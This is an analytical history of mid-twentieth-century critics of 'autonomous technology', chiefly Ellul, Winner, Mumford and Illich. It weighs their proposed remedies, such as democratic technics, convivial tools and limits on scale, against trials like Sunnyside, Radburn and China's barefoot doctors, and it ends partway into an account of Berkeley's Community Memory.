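# Remedies Proposed by Critics of Autonomous Technology and How They Fared

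## What critics of autonomous technology feared

Autonomous technology is the thesis that technology develops according to its own requirements and that people adapt to it more than they direct it. The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, used the phrase for any view that technology has somehow slipped out of human control. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1964) had stated the idea in its strongest form in *The Technological Society*, but Winner found versions of it in people as different as Thomas Carlyle, the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith.

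Between the 1930s and the 1990s, several writers, six of them especially important, held some form of the autonomous technology thesis and also proposed remedies. These were tools that their users direct, limits on scale, deliberate disconnection, refusal, and a say for ordinary citizens over new technology. People tried some of these remedies, or similar ones, and the results are evidence for anyone who wants to keep human influence over large institutions, including those that AI now helps to run.

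- Lewis Mumford (1895–1990), an American historian of cities and machines, wrote *Technics and Civilization* (1934) and the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970).
- Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) taught at the University of Bordeaux and had been a leader in the wartime Resistance. His main book on technology came out in French in 1954 and in English ten years later.
- E. F. Schumacher (1911–1977), a German-born economist who worked for Britain's National Coal Board, wrote *Small Is Beautiful* (1973).
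- Ivan Illich (1926–2002), an Austrian-born Catholic priest who left the active ministry, wrote *Deschooling Society* (1971) and *Tools for Conviviality* (1973).
- Langdon Winner (born 1944) came to the subject as a student at Berkeley during the protests of the 1960s. He followed his 1977 book with *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986).
- Richard Sclove, founder of the Loka Institute, which campaigned for a public voice in science policy, wrote *Democracy and Technology* (1995).

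### Three ways to lose control

Winner grants at the outset that the thesis of autonomous technology looks bizarre on the surface, but it does not claim that machines have wills. He compares the situation to a car with somebody at the wheel, where the relation between driver and car is not the one people expect. Three mechanisms could produce this relation: the most efficient method drives out the others, purposes change to fit the equipment, and people come to depend on systems they cannot alter.

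Ellul defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, including office organisation, teaching, propaganda and sport as well as the use of machines. In each field, people compare the available methods, and once they find the one that gives the most result for the effort, anyone who prefers another has to justify choosing a less efficient one. Ellul called this automatism. His example, reprinted in No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010), is surgery. He thought that when surgeons learn to perform a previously impossible operation, nobody chooses whether to make it part of medicine; the operation "simply is".

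The surgical example is weaker than it looks. Patients refuse operations, and two treatments may differ in pain, cost and the years of life they add, so neither is best until somebody decides which of these matters. Ellul saw this difficulty and replied that a person drops an excellent method only because it turned out to be less efficient from another point of view. That reply protects the claim but makes it very hard to test, since any choice can then be explained as a judgment about efficiency. It also moves the human decision to the choice of a point of view, which raises the question of who makes that choice.

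Ellul added that techniques create the need for more techniques. When households grind up kitchen waste and flush it down the sink, the waste pollutes the rivers, and engineers then need a way to add oxygen to the water so that bacteria can break the waste down. Nobody had planned to oxygenate rivers. He concluded that technical progress within any one civilisation is irreversible, though he said this only of techniques taken together. Refuting him would therefore take a whole society that gave up a large family of techniques and stayed intact, rather than a community that gave up a single machine.

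Winner used the term reverse adaptation for a pattern he found in large systems, the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means. In the usual picture of a tool, a person chooses an instrument to get something they want, uses it, and judges the result by that aim. Winner thought this sequence was the exception in large systems, because most people meet the process at only one point, as an employee somewhere in the middle or a customer at the end.

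His clearest everyday case is the American college entrance examination. It is meant to show colleges how well a pupil has been educated, but the scoring computer reads only pencil marks in squares, so the examiners set only questions that can be answered that way. Teachers and pupils soon learn what the test rewards, and many pupils spend most of their last school year practising for it. Writing gradually disappears from lessons because the test does not include it. Without anyone deciding that it should, a good education comes to mean in practice whatever the test can measure.

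Winner's evidence here is thin. It consists of a general worry about pupils' writing and a remark by an official of the testing organisation that teachers would not require writing unless the College Board did. The remark also counts partly against Winner, since it implies that the Board, if not the teachers, had control and could bring writing back by changing the exam. It follows too that changing the design of an instrument can change the conduct of everyone who uses it, and many of the remedies start from that idea.

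Winner described a larger version of reverse adaptation, drawing on Galbraith. A firm that has invested heavily in a plant cannot leave its supplies and sales to chance. It buys its suppliers or grows big enough to dictate terms to them. Independent customers are also a source of uncertainty, so past a certain size the managers do better to shape what customers want than to wait and find out. The need the firm began by serving becomes one more thing it plans.

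People can become dependent on a technology without changing their purposes. Winner argued that people who rely for their existence on systems they neither understand nor control are not free to change those systems. His example was his own electric typewriter. Each time he switched it on, he said, he voted for Consolidated Edison, the New York power company, and for everything connected to it. He had no way to vote for a different sort of power company. He could unplug the typewriter, but most things in a modern household need electricity.

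The novelist Arthur Koestler had blamed modern people for not bothering to learn how their taps and light switches work. Winner thought this unfair, because nobody can learn more than a small part of what they would need to know. Specialists hardly understand more than anyone else outside their own field, and sometimes even within it. He cited a presidential panel of the late 1960s that studied the US Department of Defense and often could not find out where an important decision had come from or who was to blame for it.

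Winner fairly presents the objection that this kind of ignorance is a relief, since a passenger can fly without understanding the airline and has better things to do with the time. He answers that access does not give the passenger influence, because he uses the service but has no part in its design, operation or aims. That seems right, but it is more doubtful that people who don't understand a system can't change it. Townspeople who know no chemistry can still get their water supply cleaned up if a council, a regulator or a rival supplier acts on their wishes. Dependence takes away control only where those channels also fail, and how often they fail is a factual question that neither Ellul nor Winner settles.

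### How strong a claim

Ellul's work drew early objections. Matlack (2014) recounts in *Confronting the Technological Society* that, at a conference discussing an essay by Ellul, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of it but said that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought Ellul's concept of technique was too broad. Winner defends its breadth, arguing that ordinary English now uses "technology" just as loosely.

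A more damaging complaint is that the thesis excuses people from responsibility. Seymour Melman, who studied the economics of the Pentagon, wrote that men may be captives, but only of other men, and that picturing a runaway weapons system makes it harder to do anything about the weapons. The historian Leo Marx argued similarly in a 2010 article, discussed in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, that talk of what technology does hides the people who decide who will use it and for what. Winner himself cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who offered unleashed technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes, an excuse Winner rejects. Winner also admits that his approach is one-sided and that ideas like his have sometimes been associated with fascist ones, but he defends it as a way to raise questions that the usual talk of interests and elites overlooks.

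Ellul's position is hard to pin down. In the foreword to the American edition he denies that he is a fatalist and says he is describing a probable development, which will come about if people give up their responsibility and aim only at adapting successfully. But in the last chapter he calls it vanity to pretend that anyone can check or guide the technical world. He holds both views by saying that individuals may be free, but that their acts have no influence for now on the large social mechanisms. This leaves room for very little besides personal refusal, which was more or less the remedy he favoured.

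If the last chapter is right, no remedy on a larger scale could have worked, and the reasons for any particular failure hardly matter. The other five authors needed only the weaker claim that equipment and organisations, once in place, push people towards certain habits and purposes, and that people can resist if they accept some sacrifice. The results of the remedies are therefore also a rough test of the thesis, since a remedy may fail either because technology is beyond control or because the remedy was poor.

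### Rules for technology, or technology as rules

Near the end of his book, Winner sorted the reformers of his day into two camps by how they defined the problem. One camp holds that technology *requires* legislation. Its members see new machines as causing certain effects, some of them bad. They try to predict these effects, put a price on them, share the costs and risks more fairly, and get the resulting rules past the usual interest groups. They typically ask how much the public will pay for cars that do not pollute. Winner placed most of the environmental movement in this camp, along with Ralph Nader's consumer campaigns and technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions. He acknowledged that the camp had already influenced major environmental and consumer laws.

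The other camp holds that technology *is* legislation. Technical forms order how people live, much as a constitution does, but engineers and firms assemble them piece by piece with hardly any debate. Winner compared the public to delegates who slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787. Even if all cars ran clean, a town built around them would still determine how far people live from their work and what happens to those who cannot drive, and a study of exhaust fumes would not cover these effects. Anyone who accepts this view will want to change the equipment and the organisation, since different ideas of social life require different technologies.

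Winner put free schools, communes, worker self-management and appropriate technology (equipment that suits local skills, resources and needs) in this second group. He declined to name the group and called it disjointed and feeble. Most of the remedies the six critics proposed belong here by the same test. Mumford wanted production on a scale that the producers could direct, Illich wanted tools that let people do more without experts, Schumacher wanted cheaper and smaller equipment for poor regions, and Winner suggested disconnecting a system for a time to learn what it does to people. Technology assessment began as work by experts for legislators, which places it with the rules and safeguards. It moved some way towards the second group when its organisers let lay citizens question the experts and write the conclusions, a change that Sclove and others advocated in the United States.

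The two camps overlap more than Winner suggested. A law can force a change of design, and small equipment may need a subsidy or a building code before anyone can use it. He argues against relying on rules alone because the decision to use a technology at all usually matters more than any decision about how to use it, so regulators may end up putting "a more elegant administrative facade" on unchanged arrangements. Some of the trials offer evidence on this prediction.

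### Four questions for a trial

The counterculture of the late 1960s shows why popularity is a poor measure of a remedy's success. In Winner's account, its clothes, music and language caught on and managers wore bell-bottoms, but the technical networks everyone depended on continued as before.

The first question about each remedy is whether anyone tried it as its author proposed it. Very often people tried a related idea under the same name, and the result then tells us only a little about the original. The second is whether the trial lasted after the founders left or the grant ran out or, for a disconnection that its organisers planned as temporary, whether the lessons lasted. The third is whether the remedy spread beyond the people who began it and, if so, whether its political aim spread with the product. The fourth is whether it changed a decision or a design, meaning that a government,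 firm or community did something it would not otherwise have done, or that the equipment or organisation came out different. Both kinds of change are hard to establish because we have to guess what would have happened anyway, and a well-attended meeting or a respectful official reply is not enough evidence.

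## Democratic technics: production directed by the people who do it

Mumford (1964) gave the shortest statement of his remedy late in his career, in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*. He argued that authoritarian and democratic technologies had existed side by side since late Neolithic times in the Near East, and that the authoritarian kind was about to wipe out the democratic kind.

Democratic technics is small-scale production actively directed by the craftsman or farmer who does it. It relies mainly on human skill and animal energy, though it can use machines as long as the worker directs them. Its output is limited, but it needs few resources and people practise it in many places, so it adapts well and recovers quickly after a disaster.

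Lewis Mumford used the term "authoritarian technics" for large, centrally directed systems in which people serve as parts. He dated them to around the fourth millennium BC, when kings combined writing, mathematics, irrigation and forced labour into what he called human machines, meaning the work gang, the army and the bureaucracy. These systems grew enough food to feed cities, which is one reason people put up with them. They were also fragile, because villages resisted them and a single break in the chain of command could stop the whole system.

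Mumford thought automation removed that weakness by replacing the servants earlier rulers had depended on, who might disobey, with processes that have no purposes of their own. He thought nobody was in charge of the result, since the managers and scientists were trapped too. This view is close to the thesis of autonomous technology, although he called the essay a warning, not a prediction.

Mumford's definition of democratic technics has a gap. He says democracy means giving final authority to the whole community rather than to any part of it, but his test for democratic technics is only that the workshop directs its own work. His example is the pottery of fifth-century Athens, because no ruler left a mark on it. But Athenian workshops also used slaves. A workshop can be independent of a ruler while the people in it are not free, so the test also has to include who gives the orders inside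 the workshop.

### The bribe and the way out

Ancient systems of this kind controlled people by force, while modern ones do it by supplying them generously, which Mumford called a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may claim food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in amounts that only a few people once enjoyed. In return, they must ask for nothing the system does not provide and take whatever it offers in the quantities that suit the system. Someone who can choose among dozens of cars but lives where there is no bus or pavement has accepted the bribe in Mumford's sense.

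This improves on Ellul's account by giving people a sensible reason for going along. It also explains why any remedy would be hard to win support for, since people would have to give up things they like, and Mumford granted that the goods were real. But he overstated the loss of choice when he wrote that anyone who opts for the system has no further choice. Later in the same essay, he is pleased that childbirth is already moving away from hospital routine and giving the initiative back to mothers, even though the rest of the system is still in place.

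His remedy reverses the terms of the bribe. People would accept fewer goods in return for a real choice between different kinds. They would move authority from the organisation to individuals and self-governing groups, and prefer variety to standardisation. They would also stop extending the system for its own sake, and cut it back until it permits "human alternatives, human interventions". He wanted cities redesigned for walkers, and leisure spent on skilled work that mass production cannot do at a profit. He noticed that the do-it-yourself movement had already been held back by attempts to sell people more machines.

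Mumford's example of human intervention was the astronaut John Glenn, who had to take over from failing automatic controls to bring his capsule home. Glenn could do this only because the capsule had manual controls and he knew how to use them. People can overrule an automatic system only if someone has built in a way to do it and kept up the skill it requires. Mumford does not develop this idea, though it may be the most practical one in the essay.

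Mumford does not explain who would do the cutting back. If the bribe works as he describes, most voters and customers have already accepted it, and he gives them no particular reason to give it up.

### Three hard cases

The rider of a bicycle decides where to go, and a fairly handy person can repair it. But democratic technics is defined by how things are produced, and most bicycles don't meet that definition because they are made in large factories from steel and rubber that no village could supply. Mumford would probably have accepted the bicycle anyway, since he allowed machines under the user's direction. In that case the democratic tool depends on an authoritarian factory, and the two kinds of technology are less separate than his history implies.

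Mumford lists irrigation among the inventions behind the first authoritarian systems. But a village scheme in which a few dozen farmers clean the channels and agree on turns still meets his definition of democratic technics, because the farmers direct the work themselves. Farmers at the top of the channel can take water before it reaches those at the bottom, so somebody needs the power to stop them, and the scheme is democratic only if the farmers at the bottom have a say in who that is. If the village draws its water from a state dam, the dam's managers decide how much there is to share.

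A rooftop solar panel connected to a national grid is the hardest case of the three. The household owns it, and few technologies are more widely scattered. But the grid company or its regulator sets the terms of connection and the price of any surplus. A standard inverter, which converts the panel's current for household use, also switches the panel off during a power cut to protect the people repairing the lines. The owner then gets no electricity from a working panel on a sunny day. A battery and a different switch would fix this. Small scale and wide distribution are therefore weak evidence here that a technology is democratic. The better test is whether the owner can still run it when the larger system stops.

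### Sunnyside and Radburn

Mumford had taken part in a practical experiment forty years before the essay. In 1923 he helped to found the Regional Planning Association of America, according to Halton's *A Brief Biography of Lewis Mumford (1895-1990)*. Its small circle of architects, planners and writers disliked how speculative builders were spreading cities outwards. They proposed replacing the big city altogether with networks of compact, autonomous communities, according to the chapter *New Deal Regional Planning and Greenbelt Towns*.

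The group's building company, the City Housing Corporation, bought vacant land in Queens in 1924, and by 1928 it had built homes there for more than 1,200 families. *Sunnyside Gardens Historic District* (Kurshan, Harrison and Horak, 2007), a report for New York's landmarks commission, explains how the company kept the homes affordable for working families. It limited investors' returns to 6 per cent. Buyers put down a tenth of the price and had 22 years to pay off the first mortgage, when most lenders required repayment within five to seven. The buildings covered only 28 per cent of the land, and most of the rest was garden, including shared courts that residents' associations looked after. The designers wanted to close some streets and use larger blocks, but the borough engineer made them follow the city's street grid. According to The Cultural Landscape Foundation's *Sunnyside Gardens*,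 Mumford was one of the first residents.

Radburn, on farmland in New Jersey, was supposed to escape that compromise. It was planned as a town of 25,000 people, with footpaths that kept walkers away from cars. Construction began in 1928, and the stock market crashed about six months after the first families moved in. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, some owners lost their homes to foreclosure, sales no longer covered the company's debts, and the backers would not put in more money without a return. The company went bankrupt in 1934. It had finished slightly less than half of the plan according to the National Park Service's *National Historic Landmark Nomination*, or less than a quarter according to WTTW's *Radburn, New Jersey*. Builders later filled the empty lots with ordinary suburban houses.

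The parts the company finished have lasted. The Radburn Association, a residents' body, kept the common parks through the bankruptcy and still had them when the Park Service made Radburn a national landmark in 2005. At New York's 2007 hearing on protecting Sunnyside, 138 people spoke in favour and 27 against, Kurshan and colleagues report, and the city went ahead with the protection.

The designs also spread, but without much of their purpose. Planners borrowed from Radburn for Greenbelt, Maryland, and later for Reston, Virginia. The company's practice of guaranteeing its buyers' mortgages was a forerunner of the federal mortgage insurance of 1934, which financed many of the sprawling suburbs that the association had been founded to prevent.

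The two places tell us only a little about democratic technics, because the group built homes and not workshops. Sunnyside's residents worked in offices and factories that other people directed. They did not direct the building of their homes either, since the architects and Alexander Bing, the property developer who ran the company, made those decisions. People in the property business called the scheme regimented. Platform's *Radburn Rackets* reprints a 1929 booklet in which one of the group's architects mocked the charge by drawing a father evicted because his daughter had jaywalked.

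Residents did get a share in running the common land and the recreation programmes, but some buyers were kept out. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Sunnyside had restrictive covenants of the kind that excluded buyers by race, ethnicity or religion. Radburn had none in writing, but estate agents discouraged Black and Jewish buyers, and the company's administrators and the community association kept up the exclusion informally. Mumford's remedy gives authority to autonomous groups, but his definition of democracy puts what is common to everyone above the claims of any group, and at Radburn the group used its authority to put its own claims first.

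### From electric power to walking out

The planners of the 1920s had a technical reason for their confidence. Steam had favoured big factories near coal and railways, but wires could carry electricity almost anywhere. Kurshan and colleagues report that the association expected power grids and modern transport to make it easier to spread people across a region. Mumford likewise hoped in *Technics and Civilization* (1934) that electric power would be the basis of smaller, more scattered industry. Electricity does allow this, but it also lets one company supply a whole region from a few giant power stations, and utilities mostly chose to do that.

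By 1970, in *The Pentagon of Power*, Mumford had reduced this hope to a piece of advice. He wrote that the gates of the technocratic prison would open as soon as "we choose to walk out". A historian reviewing the book that November in The New York Review of Books found this unconvincing even as rhetoric. He agreed with much of the diagnosis, but he thought Mumford blamed scientists for what were really political decisions, comparable to whether a government supports farm prices. He argued that if the most conscientious scientists resigned, less thoughtful ones would do the work. He also pointed out that no pre-industrial society had abolished famine for long, and that most of the world's people believed, for reasons that seemed good to them, that modern technology had made them much better off.

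Swer (2004), in *Technics and (para)praxis*, defends Mumford by arguing that withdrawal was only the first step. On this reading, large technical systems depend on a shared picture of the world in which only measurable and mechanical things count, and reformers who still hold that picture will build the same system again. People therefore have to step back, form a different picture, and rebuild their physical surroundings to match it. Swer also reports Rosalind Williams's reply that the systems are real even if the myths behind them are illusions, and Robert Casillo's question of where anyone could withdraw to when the system is everywhere.

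Swer is probably right about what Mumford meant, but that doesn't help the remedy much, because its later steps are even vaguer than the first. Changing the minds of a few thousand readers doesn't stop a power station if they keep paying their bills.

Winner objected to reviving craft production on the grounds that the world that supported it has vanished. Mumford's 1964 essay provides some evidence for this. Mumford says that the old systems never fully absorbed the villages, and that farming took up about 90 per cent of all labour at the time. Villagers could hold out because they grew their own food and had their own skills. A modern city-dweller who buys everything has nothing similar to fall back on, so anyone who wanted craft production to be more than a hobby would also have to restore the land, training and local markets it depends on.

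### Requiring authority or merely suiting it

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) returned to Mumford's two kinds of technology and asked what it could mean to call a machine authoritarian. He wrote that people who say this are making one of two claims. The stronger is that a technology *requires* a particular form of authority, in the practical sense that a car requires wheels. Friedrich Engels held this view of cotton mills, arguing that the steam engine fixes the working hours and somebody has to enforce them even if the workers own the mill. The weaker claim is that a technology is *strongly compatible* with some form of authority but could work without it. Either claim may concern conditions inside the system, such as who gives orders in the plant, or outside it, such as how the rest of society is governed.

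Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular political arrangement is the atom bomb, because any government that owns one needs a rigid and closed chain of command around it. With nuclear power he worried more about the effects on the wider society. If utilities ran reactors on recycled plutonium, thieves might steal some, and the state would have strong reasons to vet workers, tap telephones and perhaps even suspend ordinary legal protections to get it back. Advocates of solar power claimed only that it suits a democratic society, not that it guarantees one. They argued that engineers can sensibly build solar equipment in small units on many sites, and that local people can understand and manage it. Winner thought the result would depend on both the equipment and the institutions, as the solar panel that stops working in a power cut illustrates.

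Experience since then supports him on solar power more clearly than on nuclear power. France has used recycled plutonium in its reactors for decades and is still a democracy. It guards the fuel closely, so the internal requirement seems real, but the effect on other people's liberties has been much smaller than he feared. However, he was describing a risk, and the worst effects would follow a successful theft of plutonium.

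If a technology requires a certain kind of authority, the decision that matters is whether to adopt it. People can still change the design or ownership of a technology that is only compatible with that authority, though this gets harder as they invest in the first version and get used to it. By 1970 Mumford was treating the whole system as one that required such authority, which left withdrawing from it as the only choice.

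Claims that a technology requires hierarchy also deserve suspicion, because they are convenient for whoever is at the top. Winner discusses the business historian Alfred Chandler, who found that American railways needed large hierarchies of managers to run safely and on time. Others pointed to car-assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence that workers could run complex production themselves. Winner leaves the question open, but observes that moral arguments for giving workers a say tend to fail as soon as someone answers that this is no way to run a railroad.

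His best-known example is the design of the overpasses on Long Island. Robert Moses, who controlled much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, built some two hundred low ones, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography, said that Moses did this to keep buses off his parkways, and so to keep poor and Black people from reaching the public park at Jones Beach.

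The German sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this story in a 1999 article, *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* He argued that American parkways already barred buses and other commercial vehicles, so Moses did not need low bridges to exclude them, and that there were other roads to the beach. He regarded the story as a parable that scholars had repeated without checking. In his view, a structure's power comes from the authority people give it, not from its shape.

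His criticism weakens the example more than the argument. By Winner's own account, Moses also kept people out of Jones Beach by vetoing a railway extension, an ordinary official decision that required no physical barrier. But a later government can quickly repeal a ban on buses, while a nine-foot bridge stays until somebody pays to replace it.

Winner's argument about the tomato harvester does not depend on anyone's motives. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picks a whole row in one pass and saves five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Two researchers who studied the controversy found that the inventors had not intended these losses. Lawyers for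 farmworkers later sued the university for spending public money to benefit a few private interests, and the case was still open when Winner wrote.

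## Convivial tools: equipment anyone can use for their own ends

The bicycle was an awkward case for Mumford because it is made in large factories, but not for Ivan Illich, who judged a tool mainly by what it does for its user. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) named the bicycle, the steel axe, the pump and the nylon fishing line as inventions that had made labour more efficient. He thought that before such inventions, some people could live freely only if others served them.

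Illich defined a tool as convivial to the extent that anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. One person's use must not stop others from using the tool equally, and users should not need a certificate. Nobody should have to use the tool just because it exists, and people should be able to express their own meaning through it. Illich knew that "convivial" suggests tipsy good cheer in English, and he applied the word to tools rather than people, hoping to avoid the confusion.

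Illich called anything rationally designed for a purpose a "tool". His examples include drills, syringes and brooms, but also power stations, cornflake factories, school curricula, marriage laws and whole institutions that produce "education" or "decisions". In *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, a Marxist commentary on the book, Cleaver complained that the word sometimes covers so much that it means nothing.

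Illich's broad definition of a tool causes one difficulty. He says that a law allowing only dentists to use a dentist's drill doesn't change the nature of the drill, just as a murder doesn't change the nature of a knife. But by his definition, the law is also a tool. A defender of almost any machine could use the same argument to blame the rules around the machine rather than the machine. Judging the equipment and its rules together works better.

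Illich accepted some large or advanced tools. Trains have to run on tracks and stop at fixed places, and he expected that in some countries, at least for a time, most electricity would not come from people's backyards. A convivial society could keep some schools and some fast trains between cities, as long as they did not crowd out everything else. But he called multilane highways, strip mines and compulsory school systems destructive, whoever owned them.

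### Six ways a tool can grow too big

Illich believed that institutions pass a second watershed, after which added harm exceeds added benefit. His chapter on "the multiple balance" lists six kinds of harm that follow.

- Biological degradation is damage to the natural environment that people need to survive.
- Radical monopoly is the dominance of one kind of product over a need that people used to meet for themselves.
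- Overprogramming means that people learn less from ordinary life and more from instruction that somebody else has planned. A city child can work the television but has no chance to see how it works.
- Polarisation is the concentration of power as tools grow, because there are always fewer crane drivers than people pushing wheelbarrows.
- Obsolescence is change so fast that the past stops being a guide. Illich worried especially about law, which depends on new cases resembling old ones.
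- Frustration sets in when a tool defeats its own purpose, as he thought fast commuter traffic did. He expected this at a much lower level of power than the other five.

Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. For example, Illich argued that even if electricity were clean and shared equally, people could still come to depend on power tools for things they used to do with their own energy.

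### The car and the school

Illich called a monopoly radical when it leaves people no alternative to a type of product. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, its monopoly would not be radical, because a thirsty person could still drink water or beer. He argued that cars had removed walking as an alternative in Los Angeles. Wide roads cut through neighbourhoods, and places that used to be close together become remote for anyone on foot. People then need a car, whether a Ford or a Chevrolet, to cross the distance that cars have created.

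In his view, schools control learning more by redefining it as education than through truancy laws. People who learned elsewhere count as uneducated. Employers turn them away, teachers control the books and laboratories, and public money for looking after children goes only to people with the right diploma. As a result, self-taught people may be unable to use what they know, even if they know as much as graduates.

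Illich's best figures are about houses. In 1945, owners had built 32 per cent of the one-family homes in Massachusetts themselves or taken full responsibility for the building. By 1970 the share was 11 per cent. Tools and materials for amateur builders had improved, but building codes, unions, mortgage rules and the market had made it harder for amateurs to build. The figures suggest that these obstacles contributed to the decline, but incomes also rose in those years, and some people probably preferred to hire a builder once they could afford one.

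Illich explained well why a radical monopoly is hard to break. An ordinary monopoly benefits a few people, and only they lose when it is broken. Nearly everybody has a stake in the car, and each driver reasons that one car does little harm, so far more people oppose cars than oppose driving them. Consumer campaigns for safer cars and better roads can make things worse by increasing a society's dependence on driving.

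Illich thought people generally notice a radical monopoly too late, but the Netherlands is a partial exception. Cars were displacing bicycles there in the 1950s and 1960s. Protests over road deaths and the 1973 oil crisis helped persuade governments to build separate cycle tracks, and the Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. They also kept their cars, which is roughly the balance Illich asked for.

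### Telephone, motorway, library, computer

Ivan Illich gave the telephone as an example of a convivial institution. Anyone with a coin could call anyone else, and no official could decide what they said, even though engineers had to run the network centrally. Illich also held that nobody should have to use a convivial tool, and the telephone meets that condition less well today. When a bank sends its security codes only to mobile phones, a customer without one loses access to their account.

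A motorway meets almost none of these criteria, since its users need a licence and a vehicle, and walkers may not use it. But Illich did not object to roads or engines as such. He admired the dirt roads that Mexico built in the 1930s, where heavy trucks carried villagers, their goods and their pigs at well under twenty miles an hour. After 1945 the money went into highways between a few big centres, and many peasants had to take a bus to market or sell their pigs to a trucker. His comparison is one-sided because it leaves out what the faster roads did for sick villagers and growers of soft fruit.

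At its best, Illich wrote, the library is the prototype of a convivial tool. Readers choose what they want from open shelves, and nobody examines them on it. But the New York Public Library had moved books into vast stores, put librarians and then computers between readers and shelves, and become so expensive that it opened mainly from ten to six on weekdays, when only people with a grant to stay away from work could use it much. A cut in the city's budget would also shorten the hours, and Illich does not separate the two causes.

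Practical personal computers did not exist in 1973, but a machine that its owner can program for any purpose fits Illich's definition very well, unless the manufacturer decides which programs it will run. The computer also exposes a gap in the definition, which covers access to a tool much more fully than the ability to understand or change it. These can conflict, because a manufacturer who hides a computer's workings makes it easier for beginners to use but harder for anyone to repair or alter.

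### Limits without managers

Illich wanted the public to agree on upper limits for tools, such as how fast vehicles may go or how much energy one person may command. He did not trust experts to set them because, he said, experts put a limit just below the point where people complain too loudly. Scientists can measure what a tool does, but only the people who live with it can decide what they will put up with. He feared that officials would hold growth just short of disaster by running everyone's lives.

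Illich thought citizens would need ordinary language and the law. Language mattered because industrial societies turn activities into goods. Someone who wants to learn says they want to get an education, and the argument is then about how to share out schooling. He liked the common law because it builds on earlier cases and lets a citizen oppose a corporation as an equal in court. He also proposed "counterfoil research", which would look for early signs that a tool was becoming harmful, identify who would suffer first, and design better tools.

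Governments do sometimes set limits of this kind. Illich remarked that society could easily rule out supersonic airliners to protect the environment, and in the year his book appeared the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. The ban lasted half a century, until President Trump ordered the regulator to lift it in 2025. But the United States had acted because of the noise of sonic booms, and few passengers had to give up anything they already had.

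Giving up something familiar is much harder, as Illich's own account of voting shows. Parents who prefer church schools, childless taxpayers and opponents of compulsory schooling might together vote to cut school budgets, but he admitted that in normal times this would only make a smaller school system more legitimate. He therefore relied on a crash, which he expected very soon, in which people would lose faith in the major institutions almost overnight and turn to groups that had prepared an alternative. The oil shocks and recessions that followed produced no such crash, and he had no real plan for changing society without one.

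### Does it matter who owns the tools?

Cleaver agrees with much of Illich's criticism but thinks he blames the wrong thing. Cleaver argues that capitalists brought in machines to control workers who might go on strike, whereas Illich suggests that machines came to dominate workers because an experiment in freeing workers went wrong. Cleaver also argues that exploitation does not need industry. After the American Civil War, landowners used debt to force freed slaves to work long hours as sharecroppers with simple equipment. He concludes that getting rid of bad technologies will not free anyone while some people can still impose endless work on others.

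Illich had already answered part of this. He wrote that people who condemn Ford only for making its owners rich will believe the same factory could make the public rich. A motorway divides a town the same way whether shareholders, the state or a workers' commune owns it. How far a person travels depends on money in capitalist countries and on rank in socialist ones, but both build for speed.

This reply works against Marxists who think public ownership is enough, but not against Cleaver, who defines capitalism by imposed work rather than ownership and counts the Soviet Union as capitalist. The Soviet example therefore can't decide between Illich and Cleaver, since both can cite it as support. The sharecroppers are a stronger point in Cleaver's favour, because simple tools did not make them free. Illich allows for this, saying that retooling society will remain "a pious dream" without socialist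 ideals of justice. He seems right that changing the owner does not repair a bad design, but Cleaver also seems right that we can learn little from a tool's design alone about who benefits.

### Webs and barefoot doctors

In *Deschooling Society*, Illich had proposed "learning webs", directories through which people could find materials, someone to teach them a skill, or a partner interested in the same subject. The Learning Exchange in Evanston, Illinois, ran a telephone version in the 1970s. The internet has since made such searches routine for billions of people, but most employers who used to ask for a degree still do. By 1973 Illich was warning that new ways of delivering mass education would be easier to build than schools and less tolerable, because educators without a school's limits could condition people more thoroughly. A video site that chooses the next lesson is closer to what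 he warned about than to the directories he proposed.

Illich cited China's barefoot doctors as proof that people could radically change a major institution. These farm workers took short courses during slack periods in the fields, starting with dissecting pigs and going on to laboratory tests, bacteriology and acupuncture. They then trained alongside doctors and returned to their ordinary work, giving neighbours first aid, vaccinations and advice on birth control when needed.

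Illich claimed that in three years these health workers had raised Chinese health care to a level "unparalleled elsewhere". He relied on thin evidence, a Shanghai medical college's report that a million of them had become competent. During the Cultural Revolution, a college would have been unwise to report anything else. Cleaver doubts the example because one can see the scheme as a state saving money on health and taking over local medical traditions. Villagers had not voted for the scheme, so it tested lay competence but not public control.

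Collective farms paid the barefoot doctors, so most villages lost the money for them when China broke up the collectives around 1980. The health ministry dropped the name in 1985. Those who passed an examination became village doctors, and many of the others left medicine. Illich had wondered whether the profession would absorb them as part-timers at the bottom of its hierarchy, which is close to what happened. The idea spread beyond China, though. It influenced the World Health Organization's 1978 declaration on primary care, and many poor countries now train community health workers, usually under professional supervision.

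### From a record shop to the personal computer

The engineer Lee Felsenstein, a veteran of Berkeley's Free Speech Movement, led the most consequential trial. In 1973 he, Efrem Lipkin, Mark Szpakowski and others opened Community Memory, a public electronic noticeboard whose first terminal stood in a Berkeley record shop, according to the Computer History Museum's *Lee Felsenstein*. It ran on an obsolete mainframe that, as *Open Collective Memory Systems* (2021) recounts, the group had scrounged from a friendly company.

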